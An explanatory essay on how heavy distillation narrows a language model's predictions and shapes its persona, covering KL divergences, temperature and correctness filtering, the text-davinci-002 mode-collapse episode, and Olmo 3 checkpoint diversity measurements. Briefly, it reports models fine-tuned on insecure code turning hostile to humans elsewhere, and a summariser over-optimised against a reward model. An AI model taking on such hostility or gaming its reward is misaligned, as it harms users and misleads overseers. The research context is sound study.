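# How heavy distillation changes a language model's predictive knowledge and persona

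## Base models, distillation and the claim to be tested

A large language model is a computer program that gives a probability to every possible next piece of a text. In pretraining, developers fit the model to a very large collection of documents. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but has no settled way of answering a question. In post-training, they turn the base model into an assistant. When they use distillation, they do much of the post-training by training a new model, the student, to reproduce the output of a stronger model, the teacher.

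Distillation works and takes little compute, so many reasoning models (models that write out long working before they answer) have been trained heavily with it. A base model can predict novelists, lawyers, angry forum users and algebra textbook writers. Training it on hundreds of thousands of answers from one or two teacher models pulls it towards predicting one kind of writer, and it is unclear how much of its ability to predict the others is lost.

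### Predicting text by many writers

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the beginning "The doctor said the scan was", a base model might put 40% on "clear", 5% on "inconclusive" and the rest on thousands of other tokens (these numbers are invented). Training compares this prediction with the token that actually came next in the document and applies a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The penalty is 0.92 if the next token was "clear" and 3.0 if it was "inconclusive". Over many documents, the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies, so a base model scores best by spreading probability over several tokens wherever real text continues in several ways. To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

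The likely next word after the same six words changes with the text they appear in. Late in a hospital drama, bad news becomes more likely. In a letter of complaint to the hospital, the next word may well be "lost". Much of the prediction depends on who is writing and why, which the model has to infer from the text so far. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, give an example in *The Persona Selection Model* from the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's assistants. The base model completed a short story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, for a reference, unaware that he is after the same job. In the completion, David gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model needed some representation of what each character wanted and knew, and of the sort of author who would tell such a story. Similarly, predicting a speech by Barack Obama calls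 for a model of Obama, and predicting a forum thread calls for a model of each participant.

This is the basis of the simulator view, which the pseudonymous researcher janus put forward in 2022. In *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), janus describes a prompt to a base model as a window into possible worlds. The model fills in whatever the prompt leaves open, such as who is speaking or what happened earlier, differently in each continuation, so repeated samples soon become stories that contradict one another. On this view, the base model resembles the machinery that runs the characters it writes and is not itself any of them.

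Marks and colleagues extend the idea to assistants in what they call the persona selection model, which they don't claim is original. A developer can get a crude assistant out of a base model with no further training by formatting the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and letting the model fill in the Assistant's lines. Post-training then refines that character, roughly within the range of characters that pretraining supplied. Under this theory, training on a response to a prompt should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would respond that way. Marks and colleagues use this prediction to explain why models trained to write insecure code expressed hostility to humans in unrelated conversations, and why the effect went away when the training prompts asked for insecure code. A person who adds a vulnerability without being asked is probably malicious, but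 adding one on request is following instructions.

By this rule, each of the 800,000 distillation answers, all in one voice, is evidence about who the Assistant is, so distillation should strongly shape that character. The theory does not imply that the other characters vanish from the model. *The persona selection model*, a short companion page from Anthropic, also cautions that the theory may fit models with longer and more intensive post-training less well, because models learn to simulate personas in pretraining. Heavy distillation is a good place to look for that failure.

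### What happens in post-training

The standard recipe goes back to InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI described in March 2022. RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* lists its three steps. First, supervised fine-tuning continues next-token training on example conversations with good answers. Next, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a separate reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. When the scores come from human preferences, the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

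Later recipes repeat and rearrange these steps. Recipes for reasoning models add reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, so no reward model is necessary. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model from the company DeepSeek, describes four stages: fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on about 800,000 further examples, and a final round of reinforcement learning.

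Such a recipe can use distillation in three ways. Suppose the teacher assigns probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% to three possible next words.

In trace distillation, the teacher writes out its reasoning and answer, and developers fine-tune the student on that text. Each sample shows the student only one word at this point in the text, the one the teacher drew. Over many unfiltered samples, the words still appear in the proportions 60, 30 and 10. Sebastian Raschka, who writes the newsletter *Ahead of AI*, points out that this is not distillation in the traditional sense, though DeepSeek's use of the word has become common.

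Traditionally, "distillation" means soft-label distillation, in which the student learns all three percentages at once. Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between teacher and student, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when the two give every token the same probability. Each position in the text provides far more information than in trace distillation, but developers need the teacher's probabilities as well as its text.

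In on-policy distillation, the student writes the response and the teacher scores every token of it. *Muted Distillation* (2026) gives the score as log p(teacher) − log p(student), using the probability each model assigns to the token the student chose. If the teacher gives a word a probability of 10% and the student gives it 40% and then picks it, the score is log(0.1/0.4), about −1.4, and training makes the student less likely to pick that word. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) lists three versions of this calculation, which cover the whole vocabulary, only the tokens the student rates most likely, or only the token it sampled. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) attributes the method's appeal to the fact that the student trains on its own text. A student trained only on its teacher's text hasn't learned how to continue after its own mistakes, so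 its errors compound. In *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens*, the blogger nrehiew places the method between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, because the target comes from a teacher but the data come from the student. Some developers now use several specialist teachers and route each question to the teacher for its domain, as *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains.

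### How much is heavy

The clearest public case is the set of six students that DeepSeek released alongside R1 in January 2025. They range from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), against 671 billion for R1. DeepSeek trained them on the same examples it had used in training R1. *DeepSeek-R1* reports 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens each, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total, and each student went through them two or three times. That is a lot of data for post-training, though little compared with a pretraining corpus, which now runs to trillions of tokens. According to the first version of the paper, DeepSeek only fine-tuned the students, with no reinforcement learning afterwards.

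Mathematics and code supply 75% of the training examples and, because their traces are long, 92% of the tokens. General material such as writing, role-play and open-ended questions makes up 22% of the examples but 6% of the tokens. About 600,000 reasoning traces came from an intermediate checkpoint of R1. DeepSeek drew most of the rest from the fine-tuning data of an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, including questions about the model's own identity. For the general material, DeepSeek asked for reasoning in short paragraphs, in a conversational tone and without technical formatting. The sample traces in the report are all written as first-person thinking aloud, with frequent uses of "Okay" and "Hmm".

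DeepSeek's comparison shows why other developers took up the method. The company trained a 32-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba's Qwen family with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The resulting model solved 47.0% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, while the distilled student of the same size solved 72.6%.

Training recipes have since changed. In *How distillation is used today*, Nathan Lambert (2026) says that the usual fine-tuning set has around a million prompts with high-quality completions, and that this stage is why some Chinese models call themselves Claude. But he argues that distillation now contributes less to the final model than it used to, because developers have scaled up the reinforcement learning that follows. The strongest model is also often not the best teacher, and teams working on openly documented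 projects such as Olmo 3 have struggled to get good results from the strongest models available. So "heavily distilled" describes the fine-tuning data of many current models quite well, but it describes their training as a whole much less well than it described the training of DeepSeek's six students.

### The mode-collapse episode of 2022

The worry predates reasoning models. In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus compared davinci, the base model of OpenAI's GPT-3 series, with text-davinci-002, a version that followed instructions. When asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 almost always answered that there is no one answer to the question, and it gave many of the tokens in that reply a probability above 99%. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Its answers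 were still skewed when janus recast the question as the roll of a fair die.

Two further tests suggested that overconfidence was not the only problem. The first tried the obvious remedy for overconfidence, which is to raise the temperature, a setting that flattens the probabilities before the program draws a token. At 1.4 the replies barely changed, and at 1.9 they became incoherent without regaining any sensible variety. In the second test, janus edited the reply to the bugs question partway through and let the model continue. The model accommodated the edit and, more often than not, returned to nearly the same closing sentence. janus called such endpoints attractors and found nothing like them in davinci.

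The post was originally titled "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF", but janus later added a correction that, according to several credible sources, OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. RLHF had seemed a natural explanation because reinforcement learning rewards a model for finding one answer that scores well, not for preserving the spread of possible answers.

Text-davinci-002, the model that made mode collapse famous, was partly distilled. *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces its entry in OpenAI's model index. According to the index, OpenAI made the model by supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations that people wrote and on model outputs that human labellers had rated 7 out of 7. OpenAI called this method FeedME, and the index describes it as distilling the best completions from all of the company's models. OpenAI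 did not use reinforcement learning until the next version, text-davinci-003.

This is weaker evidence against distillation than it first appears. The index does not give the share of human-written text in the mix or explain how OpenAI had trained the models whose outputs the labellers rated. If those models had been through reinforcement learning, fine-tuning may simply have copied a behaviour that reinforcement learning created. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) also reports that text-davinci-002 was built from a different model, code-davinci-002, whose training data included billions of lines of source code. Some of the difference from davinci could have come from that data.

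Still, the episode overturned the assumption that only reinforcement learning narrows a model. A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, defined mode collapse as a large rise in a model's confidence together with a fall in the entropy, or spread, of its outputs. It found more mode collapse in text-davinci-002 than in RLHF models, and some cases where an RLHF model had a wider spread than its base model. janus continued to think that RLHF can also cause collapse, and cited a summarising model that OpenAI had optimised too hard against a reward model, which wrote every summary to the same template with the same typos.

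### Three claims, and what could fool a test of them

The worry about heavy distillation combines three claims, which are that the student's predictions narrow, that its behaviour converges on one persona, and that it becomes harder to steer. Some of these could be true while others are false.

A model with narrow default behaviour can sometimes still be steered well. In one of janus's tests, a prompt had text-davinci-002 simulate a Python interpreter producing random numbers. The distribution was fairly flat, and flatter than davinci's on the same prompt. So a model that looked badly collapsed in question-and-answer form could still produce varied output with the right prompt.

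Persona and narrowing can also occur separately. A student could speak as one consistent character while varying its answers a good deal. Conversely, a student fine-tuned on bare mathematical solutions might settle on one method per problem without acquiring a character. "Predictions" can mean either a model's probabilities for its own next reply or its knowledge of what other people would write. A student that tells the same joke every time may still predict quite accurately how a thousand strangers would answer a survey.

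Several confounds could make distillation appear to cause changes that it didn't, or hide changes that it did. The simplest is size. A student with 1.5 billion parameters will predict many things worse than its 671-billion-parameter teacher whatever the training method, so the fair comparison is with the student's own base model. Even that comparison can be hard to arrange, because some students don't start from a general-purpose base model. Only three of DeepSeek's six did. Two others started from Qwen models specialised in mathematics, and one from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already post-trained.

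Other training stages also make it harder to isolate the effects of distillation. DeepSeek found that few-shot prompting, where the user puts worked examples before the question, consistently made R1 perform worse. This looks like a loss of steerability, but R1 had gone through two rounds of reinforcement learning as well as fine-tuning on 800,000 examples, and we cannot tell from this result how much each stage contributed.

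Chat format is easier to overlook. Researchers usually test base models on plain text and assistants inside a dialogue template, and the template alone can change the result. When janus put the Python prompt in a chat, much of text-davinci-002's even spread disappeared, although the weights and the request were the same.

DeepSeek sampled several responses to each reasoning prompt and kept only the correct ones, also discarding traces with mixed languages or long paragraphs. If a teacher solves a problem in three of ten tries and gives five different wrong answers across the other seven, its raw output contains six distinct answers, but the filtered training set contains only one. A student trained on the filtered set will be narrower than its teacher because of the filter, which would have much the same effect on answers written by people. Separating the effect of filtering from that of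 distillation requires training a second student on the same teacher's unfiltered output.

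## What the training objective predicts

Training moves a student towards the probabilities that make its average penalty smallest. For the simpler kinds of distillation, we can calculate those probabilities, and therefore how much narrowing to expect, without running an experiment.

### Entropy and the two divergences

The entropy of a distribution p is H(p) = −Σ p log p, summed over every possible next token. It is the average penalty a model would incur if its probabilities matched the real frequencies exactly. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A model that is certain of the next token has an entropy of 0, and one that splits its probability evenly over ten tokens has an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30 nats. Raising e to the entropy gives an effective number of options, which is ten in the second case.

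If a model's probabilities q differ from the real frequencies p, its average penalty rises to −Σ p log q, the cross-entropy. The excess over H(p) is the KL divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q). Swapping the two distributions changes which mistakes it penalises. Forward KL is KL(teacher‖student), an average over the tokens the teacher would write. Reverse KL is KL(student‖teacher), an average over the tokens the student would write.

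Suppose a teacher, asked to name a pet, answers "dog" 49.5% of the time, "cat" 49.5% of the time and gibberish 1% of the time. The student is too small to copy this and can learn only one of two approximations. The broad one gives 33% to "dog", 33% to "cat" and 34% to gibberish. The narrow one gives 98% to "dog", 1% to "cat" and 1% to gibberish.

| | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Broad student | 0.37 | 0.93 |
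| Narrow student | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL is lower for the broad student, because the narrow one assigns almost no probability to "cat", which the teacher generates half the time. Reverse KL is lower for the narrow student, because the broad one often generates gibberish that the teacher almost never does, while the narrow one generates "cat" so rarely that underestimating its probability adds almost nothing to the divergence. Researchers call forward KL mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak in a distribution.

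The choice of divergence matters only while the student differs from the teacher. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, point out that both divergences have the same best solution, an exact copy of the teacher, and that a student already close to the teacher learns in almost the same way under either. A student with the capacity to copy its teacher would end up assigning "dog" and "cat" 49.5% each with either divergence.

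### Which method minimises which

Soft-label distillation traditionally minimises forward KL directly. Trace distillation minimises it too, though this is less obvious, because the student never sees the teacher's probabilities. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*, set out the derivation, which starts from the forward KL between the two models' distributions over whole responses y:

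Σ p_T(y) [log p_T(y) − log p_S(y)]

Here p_T is the teacher's probability for the response and p_S is the student's. The first term does not depend on the student, so training can ignore it, which leaves −Σ p_T(y) log p_S(y). There are too many possible responses to compute this sum, so developers sample one from the teacher and estimate the sum as −log p_S of that response. This is the usual supervised fine-tuning loss, applied to text generated by the teacher.

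On-policy distillation, in which the student generates the training text, usually minimises reverse KL. The per-token score, log p(teacher) − log p(student), averages to the negative reverse KL over the student's own tokens, so raising the score lowers the divergence. The source of the text and the divergence can be chosen separately, and Zucchet and Linderman tried all four combinations. They distilled instruction-tuned Qwen3 models into a small base model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, on mathematics problems. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, whichever model generated the text. Using student-generated text raised entropy slightly, by a third to a half as much as the choice of divergence changed it.

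*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* compared an 8-billion-parameter teacher with a 1.7-billion-parameter student trained on-policy with reverse KL. On competition mathematics, 18.5% of the teacher's tokens had an entropy of at least 1 nat, against 6.8% of the student's. Reverse KL probably accounts for a good part of this gap, since changing only the divergence moves entropy in the same direction, though the student's size or starting point could also contribute. The drop in high-entropy tokens is a concern because they often occur at points in a reasoning trace where several different solutions are open.

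The same paper ran a toy experiment using a reward based on reverse KL, with 80 possible tokens, five of them more likely than the rest. The student's most likely token changed about 7 times during training with a sharply peaked teacher and about 84 times with a flatter one. So this kind of training gives the student an unsteady signal about which of the likely tokens to favour when the teacher spreads its probability more evenly.

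Even so, reverse KL doesn't always narrow a student's distribution. Zucchet and Linderman found that, in a simplified language model, it lowered the student's entropy unless the student had too many contexts to learn or the teacher's distribution was too spread out, in which case it raised entropy. On average, they saw no such reversal in their full-size models.

Forward KL follows a more exact rule. Once training has converged, and provided the student produces its probabilities in the standard way, the averages over the training data satisfy

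H(student) = H(teacher) + KL(teacher‖student)

Since KL is never negative, the student's predictions are at least as spread out as its teacher's. A student too weak to imitate its teacher becomes more uncertain than its teacher, not overconfident. The "teacher" can be any source of text, including the internet, so the rule also covers pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. There it makes the testable prediction that a model's average entropy on its training data equals its average penalty on that data. Zucchet and Linderman found that this held closely in OLMo 2, a family of openly documented models, after pretraining and after fine-tuning.

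Entropy in those models nevertheless fell during fine-tuning. The paper's explanation is that the fine-tuning text is much less varied than pretraining text, so a student can be broader than that text and still be much narrower than it was before fine-tuning. If trace distillation narrows a model, then the cause is probably the data.

### What a student copies from samples

A student model trained on a teacher's samples learns how often each output appears in the training file, including any changes developers made to those frequencies when they created the file.

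Developers usually take at least two steps to produce the training data. They first sample from the teacher at some temperature T, which raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens more likely. They then filter the samples, which multiplies the frequency of each continuation by the share of its samples that pass.

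In an invented example, a base model can begin a solution in three ways, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The base model is also its own teacher, to keep out other influences. Developers sample from it at temperature 0.6 and keep only solutions with the right final answer. Solutions that begin with A pass 90% of the time, those that begin with B 50%, and those that begin with C 10%.

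| | A | B | C | Entropy (nats) | Extra penalty on original text (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.03 | 0 |
| After sampling at 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| After the filter | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

The effective number of options drops from 2.8 to 1.8. The last column is the KL divergence from the original distribution to the new one, which measures lost predictive knowledge. If the student learns the bottom row and then has to predict text that still follows the original frequencies, its average loss is 0.38 nats per prediction higher than the base model's. The probability it gives to what actually comes next is therefore about a third lower, as a geometric average.

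Almost all of that loss comes from the filter, in particular from its effect on C, to which the student now assigns a tenth of the probability it should. The filter changes the proportions only because the three openings succeed at different rates. If all three passed 60% of the time, filtering wouldn't change them. The theory therefore predicts more narrowing on problems where one approach is much more reliable than the rest, and none from a correctness filter on a request such as "write me a limerick", which has no right answer to check.

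A user can undo the temperature step by changing the sampling temperature, but not the filtering step. If developers had used only the temperature, a user could sample the student at 1/0.6, or about 1.67, and get the original distribution back. Sampling the filtered student at that temperature gives 0.65, 0.28 and 0.07. No other temperature restores the original either, because the filter changed the proportions without regard to how likely each opening was. This may be part of why raising the temperature did so little for text-davinci-002, whose training data included model outputs that labellers had selected for quality.

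*Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that sampling settings pass into the weights. The paper fine-tuned models on each model's own unfiltered solutions to programming problems. If training copies the sampling distribution, the temperature used to generate the data and the temperature used to run the trained model should multiply. A student trained on samples at 0.6 and then run at 0.6 would behave like the original model at 0.36, which in the example above means choosing A 76% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues varied only these two temperatures for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a simple curve in the product of the two explained 75% of the variation in the model's scores, with the best results near 1.2.

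Their models didn't collapse, either. In the main experiment, which also cut off unlikely tokens during sampling, the share of hard problems that the 30-billion-parameter model solved at least once in five attempts rose from 31.1% to 54.1%. This is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning on a model's own output must leave it with a single approach, though it doesn't show that the model kept every kind of answer.

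Yan and colleagues tested the effect of temperature with a separate teacher. They drew 50,000 mathematics responses from the open model gpt-oss-120b at temperature 0.6 and another 50,000 at 1.0, then fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter student on each set. The low-temperature responses were easier to learn, and the student reached a lower penalty on them. By the entropy rule above, a lower penalty at convergence means a narrower student. Yet the student trained on the high-temperature responses scored higher, by 1.4 percentage points on AIME 2024 and 4.2 on AIME 2025. Doubling the high-temperature set to 100,000 responses left the AIME 2024 score unchanged and raised the AIME 2025 score by 2.8 points. Yan and colleagues take this as a sign that a small student can absorb only a limited amount of variety.

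Unlike the example, real training files have few responses per prompt. If a file has only one response to each prompt, a student would get the lowest possible penalty by memorising every response and giving each a probability of 1. In practice, the student has limited capacity and is trained on many similar prompts with different responses, so it learns the spread across them instead. Each additional pass through the same file should make memorisation more likely.

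### Cha and Cho's simulation

In *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models*, Cha and Cho (2025) study how a student learns from a teacher whose output is narrower than the true data distribution. Their data comes from a known mixture of several Gaussians, which form separate clouds of points on a plane. They fit a teacher with fewer components to this data, then sample from it with a selectivity parameter, β. With a larger β, more of the samples come from the teacher's heaviest component, much as a low temperature favours the most likely token. At β = 100, nearly all the samples come from that component, which covers only the bottom three clouds. Cha and Cho then fit the student, a single Gaussian, to these samples.

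They score the student on precision and recall. Precision is the average log-probability of the student's samples under the true distribution, so it is high when the student produces only plausible points. Recall is the average log-probability of samples from the true distribution under the student, so it is high when the student covers the whole true distribution. For comparison, they fit another single Gaussian directly to the true data.

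| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Student trained directly | −20.26 | −2.64 |
| Student distilled at β = 100 | −0.70 | −42.45 |

The student trained directly on the data spreads probability over all the clouds of data and the empty space between them, so many of its samples are implausible. The distilled student stays within the bottom three clouds, where it produces good samples, and assigns almost no probability to the rest of the data. The proposed explanation for why distillation makes small models look better is that a small model can't represent everything, and a selective teacher determines what it leaves out.

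The size of the collapse in recall is weak evidence about language models. A Gaussian's density falls extremely fast with distance, so a distant cloud gets a very low score, and both β = 100 and a one-component student are extreme settings. Precision equals −[H(student) + KL(student‖truth)], so a student can raise it by matching the truth better or by becoming narrower. In the three-continuation example, a perfect copy of the base model has a precision of −1.03, while the filtered student, which is a worse match, has −0.81. A model that always wrote the single most probable text would have the highest precision. Recall is the better guide to predictive knowledge because it equals negative forward KL plus a constant, so a student can raise it only by matching the truth better.

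### The same test with language models

Cha and Cho repeated the experiment with three sizes of SmolLM2, a family of small open language models. They used the pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter model as the ground truth and sampled 10 million sequences from it at temperature 1.0, each starting with the word "The" and at most 512 tokens long. They trained a 360-million-parameter teacher on these sequences from random weights. They then sampled 10 million sequences from the teacher at each of four temperatures and trained a new 135-million-parameter student on each set, also from random weights. They trained a fifth student directly on the largest model's text. They scored the students using 100,000 sequences for each measure and sampled every student at temperature 1.0.

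| Student's training data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher at 0.8 | −0.79 | −4.35 |
| Teacher at 0.875 | −2.24 | −4.24 |
| Teacher at 0.95 | −3.73 | −4.09 |
| Teacher at 1.0 | −4.52 | −4.05 |
| Largest model's text, no teacher | −5.60 | −4.01 |

Lower temperatures gave higher precision and lower recall, as in the simulation. Every student ran at temperature 1.0 in the test, so the sharpening must have been in the weights.

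The bottom two rows are the most relevant to whether distillation itself narrows a model. Replacing the original text with an unsharpened teacher's output reduced recall by 0.03, and lowering that teacher's temperature to 0.8 reduced it by another 0.30. About nine-tenths of the lost coverage therefore came from how Cha and Cho sampled the teacher, and only a tenth from using a teacher at all. The split is less clear for precision, which the unsharpened teacher alone improved by 1.07. The recall loss is also far smaller than the simulation's drop of 40 and closer to the 0.38 nats in the invented example.

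Cha and Cho tested only pretraining from scratch. They acknowledge this limit but expect the same dynamics in post-training. Their student models had no earlier knowledge to lose, whereas a reasoning student starts as a base model trained on trillions of tokens and then trains on a much smaller set of unusual text. Their experiment can't show whether that student forgets what it learned before. They also used no correctness filter, the step that caused most of the damage in the worked example, and all their text began with the same word.

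*Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) extends the argument to post-training, using another Gaussian mixture and language-model experiments. It finds that distilling a model before training it on preferences leads to what it calls a low-recall trap. Preference training amplifies small differences in what the starting model still covers, so precision on rare but desirable behaviour can collapse even while overall recall looks high. The paper recommends aligning a broad model before distilling it. If the finding holds generally, narrowing during distillation would limit what later stages can repair.

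### Where the theory stops

Distillation does not necessarily narrow the student's distribution. If the teacher is as broad as the base model and the student is trained to match its full probabilities, the optimal student is equally broad, and errors under forward KL tend to make it too broad. Narrowing can come from a low sampling temperature, filtering, reverse KL with a student that cannot match the teacher, or a teacher that was already narrow. A narrow teacher is likely in practice because most teachers have been post-trained themselves. In on-policy self-distillation, where a model learns from a copy of itself that has extra information, that information narrows the target.

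A narrow distribution also doesn't imply any particular persona. Entropy depends on the list of probabilities, not on which continuation has which probability. If C has 0.79 and A has 0.02, the entropy is still 0.57 nats, but the student now prefers a quite different way of starting. A correctness filter doesn't select a persona either, because it passes right answers whatever their tone. The objective does predict that a student will pick up its teacher's voice on prompts like those in the training file, since fitting samples copies everything that has a frequency, including how often a trace begins with "Okay". To predict a character with values and a self-description, we also need a theory of how models generalise, such as the persona selection model.

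The training objective is least informative about text unlike the training file. The penalty is an average over the contexts in that file, which for heavy distillation are mostly mathematics and code problems in a chat format. A student that matched its teacher perfectly on all of them could in principle still predict a forum thread or a hospital drama exactly as the base model did, or it could become overconfident about all other text, and the penalty would be the same. Results from OLMo 2 suggest that the effects do spread. Zucchet and Linderman had found that entropy matched the penalty on pretraining text, but after supervised fine-tuning this match held on the fine-tuning data and no longer on pretraining text. Finding out how far a student's predictions move outside its training file requires measuring real models before and after distillation. *Where does output diversity collapse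 in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) does this for a base model fine-tuned on about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two teachers.

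## Comparing released checkpoints before and after distillation

Some developers publish checkpoints of their model from the end of each training stage. Anyone can give each checkpoint the same questions, sample many answers to each question and measure how much the answers vary. If they vary less in the checkpoint fine-tuned on a teacher's traces than in the base model, the loss happened during that fine-tuning. This method requires no training, so researchers can use it on models they couldn't afford to build. However, they can't alter the developer's training recipe, which changes several things at once.

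### Measuring the spread of a set of answers

Two answers can share almost no phrases and still mean the same thing, so counting different words is a poor measure of variety. Most researchers instead use an embedding model, a smaller network that turns each text into a vector, or list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The distance between two answers is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 0 for answers with the same meaning and around 1 for unrelated ones. Embedding distance measures variety by averaging this distance over all pairs of answers to one prompt.

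The Vendi score turns the same information into an effective number of different answers. It is the exponential of an entropy, exp(−Σ λ log λ), where the λ are the eigenvalues of the K-by-K matrix of similarities between answers, divided by K so that they add up to 1. The score ranges from 1, when all the answers are identical, to K, when no two answers have any similarity.

If a model gives 16 answers that form two unrelated groups of eight identical answers, the embedding distance is 0.53 and the Vendi score is 2. If 15 answers are identical and one is unrelated, the distance is 0.125 and the score is 1.26. Both measures use the same embeddings, so agreement between them isn't independent confirmation.

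Neither measure accounts for answer quality, so a model that solves half of its problems and writes nonsense for the rest will score as more varied than one that solves them all. Quality-filtered diversity avoids this by measuring embedding distance only among correct answers, which is possible when a program can check correctness.

### Three lineages from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues applied these measures to 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, from three lineages descended from the same base model.

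Think is the heavily distilled reasoning model. Its 2.3 million training traces came from two teachers, DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen team's reasoning model QwQ-32B. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' report, describes post-training data that cover mathematics, coding, instruction following and general conversation. After training on the traces, Think went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. This stage used about 200,000 pairs and was followed by reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts.

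Instruct went through the same three stages with different data. Its 2.2 million fine-tuning examples have no reasoning traces and come from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. So Instruct is also largely distilled, and comparing it with Think doesn't show what happens without distillation. Only the six RL-Zero checkpoints show that, because their developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with rewards for mathematics, code, instruction following or a mixture.

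Karouzos and colleagues tested each checkpoint on 15 tasks, most with about 500 prompts, and sampled 16 answers per prompt. The tasks ranged from summaries, programs and mathematics to short stories and contested social questions. They deleted the reasoning traces before measuring, so the results describe only final answers. Every model ran at temperature 0.6, although the base model's recommended setting is 1.0. The lower temperature made the base model's answers slightly less varied, reducing their average embedding distance from 0.37 to 0.32, so it can't explain the much larger drops that followed.

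The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's embedding distance, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Think lost nearly all of its variety in the distillation stage. Over all of post-training, the average Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8, so sixteen samples from the finished model contain fewer than two effectively different answers. This is the clearest checkpoint evidence that heavy trace distillation coincides with a large, immediate loss of variety.

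Instruct's developers started from the Think checkpoint after fine-tuning, not from the base model. That checkpoint had 38% of the base model's spread, and fine-tuning on the Instruct data raised this to 62%. The −38 in the Instruct row therefore reflects a large loss followed by a partial recovery, which Karouzos and colleagues put at a median of 40% of what had been lost. More training on different data thus restores part of the variety that distillation removes from a model's answers. DPO then removed most of what had been restored, and Instruct finished slightly narrower than Think.

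Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data determine when and how sharply a model narrows, but not how narrow it ends up. They argue that DPO had little effect on Think because its better and worse responses were already so similar.

### Which answers became more alike

The averages conceal large differences between tasks. Here are the embedding distances for eight of them.

| Task | Base | Think | Think, reasoning off | Instruct |
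|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contested topics (PRISM) | 0.408 | 0.091 | 0.102 | 0.090 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.353 | 0.075 | 0.089 | 0.115 |
| One-sentence news summaries (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 | 0.081 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 | 0.207 |
| Short stories (WritingPrompts) | 0.540 | 0.199 | 0.245 | 0.202 |
| Real users' requests (WildBench) | 0.335 | 0.173 | 0.181 | 0.118 |
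| School word problems (GSM8K) | 0.172 | 0.051 | 0.052 | 0.078 |
| Competition geometry (MATH) | 0.198 | 0.122 | 0.089 | 0.101 |

Karouzos and colleagues emphasise the value-laden tasks, where Think lost 78% of its spread on PRISM and 79% on TruthfulQA. They attribute this to Think's two teachers, which they say cannot represent the range of perspectives that such questions call for. This explanation is doubtful, because Think lost 80% on XSum, a news summarisation task that hardly involves values, but only 48% on WildBench, which the paper also classes as value-laden. Instruct, which had a wider range of sources, also lost as much on PRISM as Think did. Whatever the cause, the loss on PRISM is worrying, because people disagree about its topics for good reasons and a model that always gives one answer could influence many users.

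Embedding distance on PRISM can fall without a loss of viewpoints. Karouzos and colleagues ran a second test with a classifier that judges whether one answer implies or contradicts another. A score of 0 means the answers all imply one another, 1 means they are neutral on balance, and anything higher means contradictions outweigh agreement. On PRISM, the base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95. Think's answers were much closer together in embedding distance than the base model's, but they contradicted one another nearly as often. Think may still take different sides in a uniform style, or it may just be inconsistent; the results don't show which. Finding out which views were lost would require labeling the position each answer takes.

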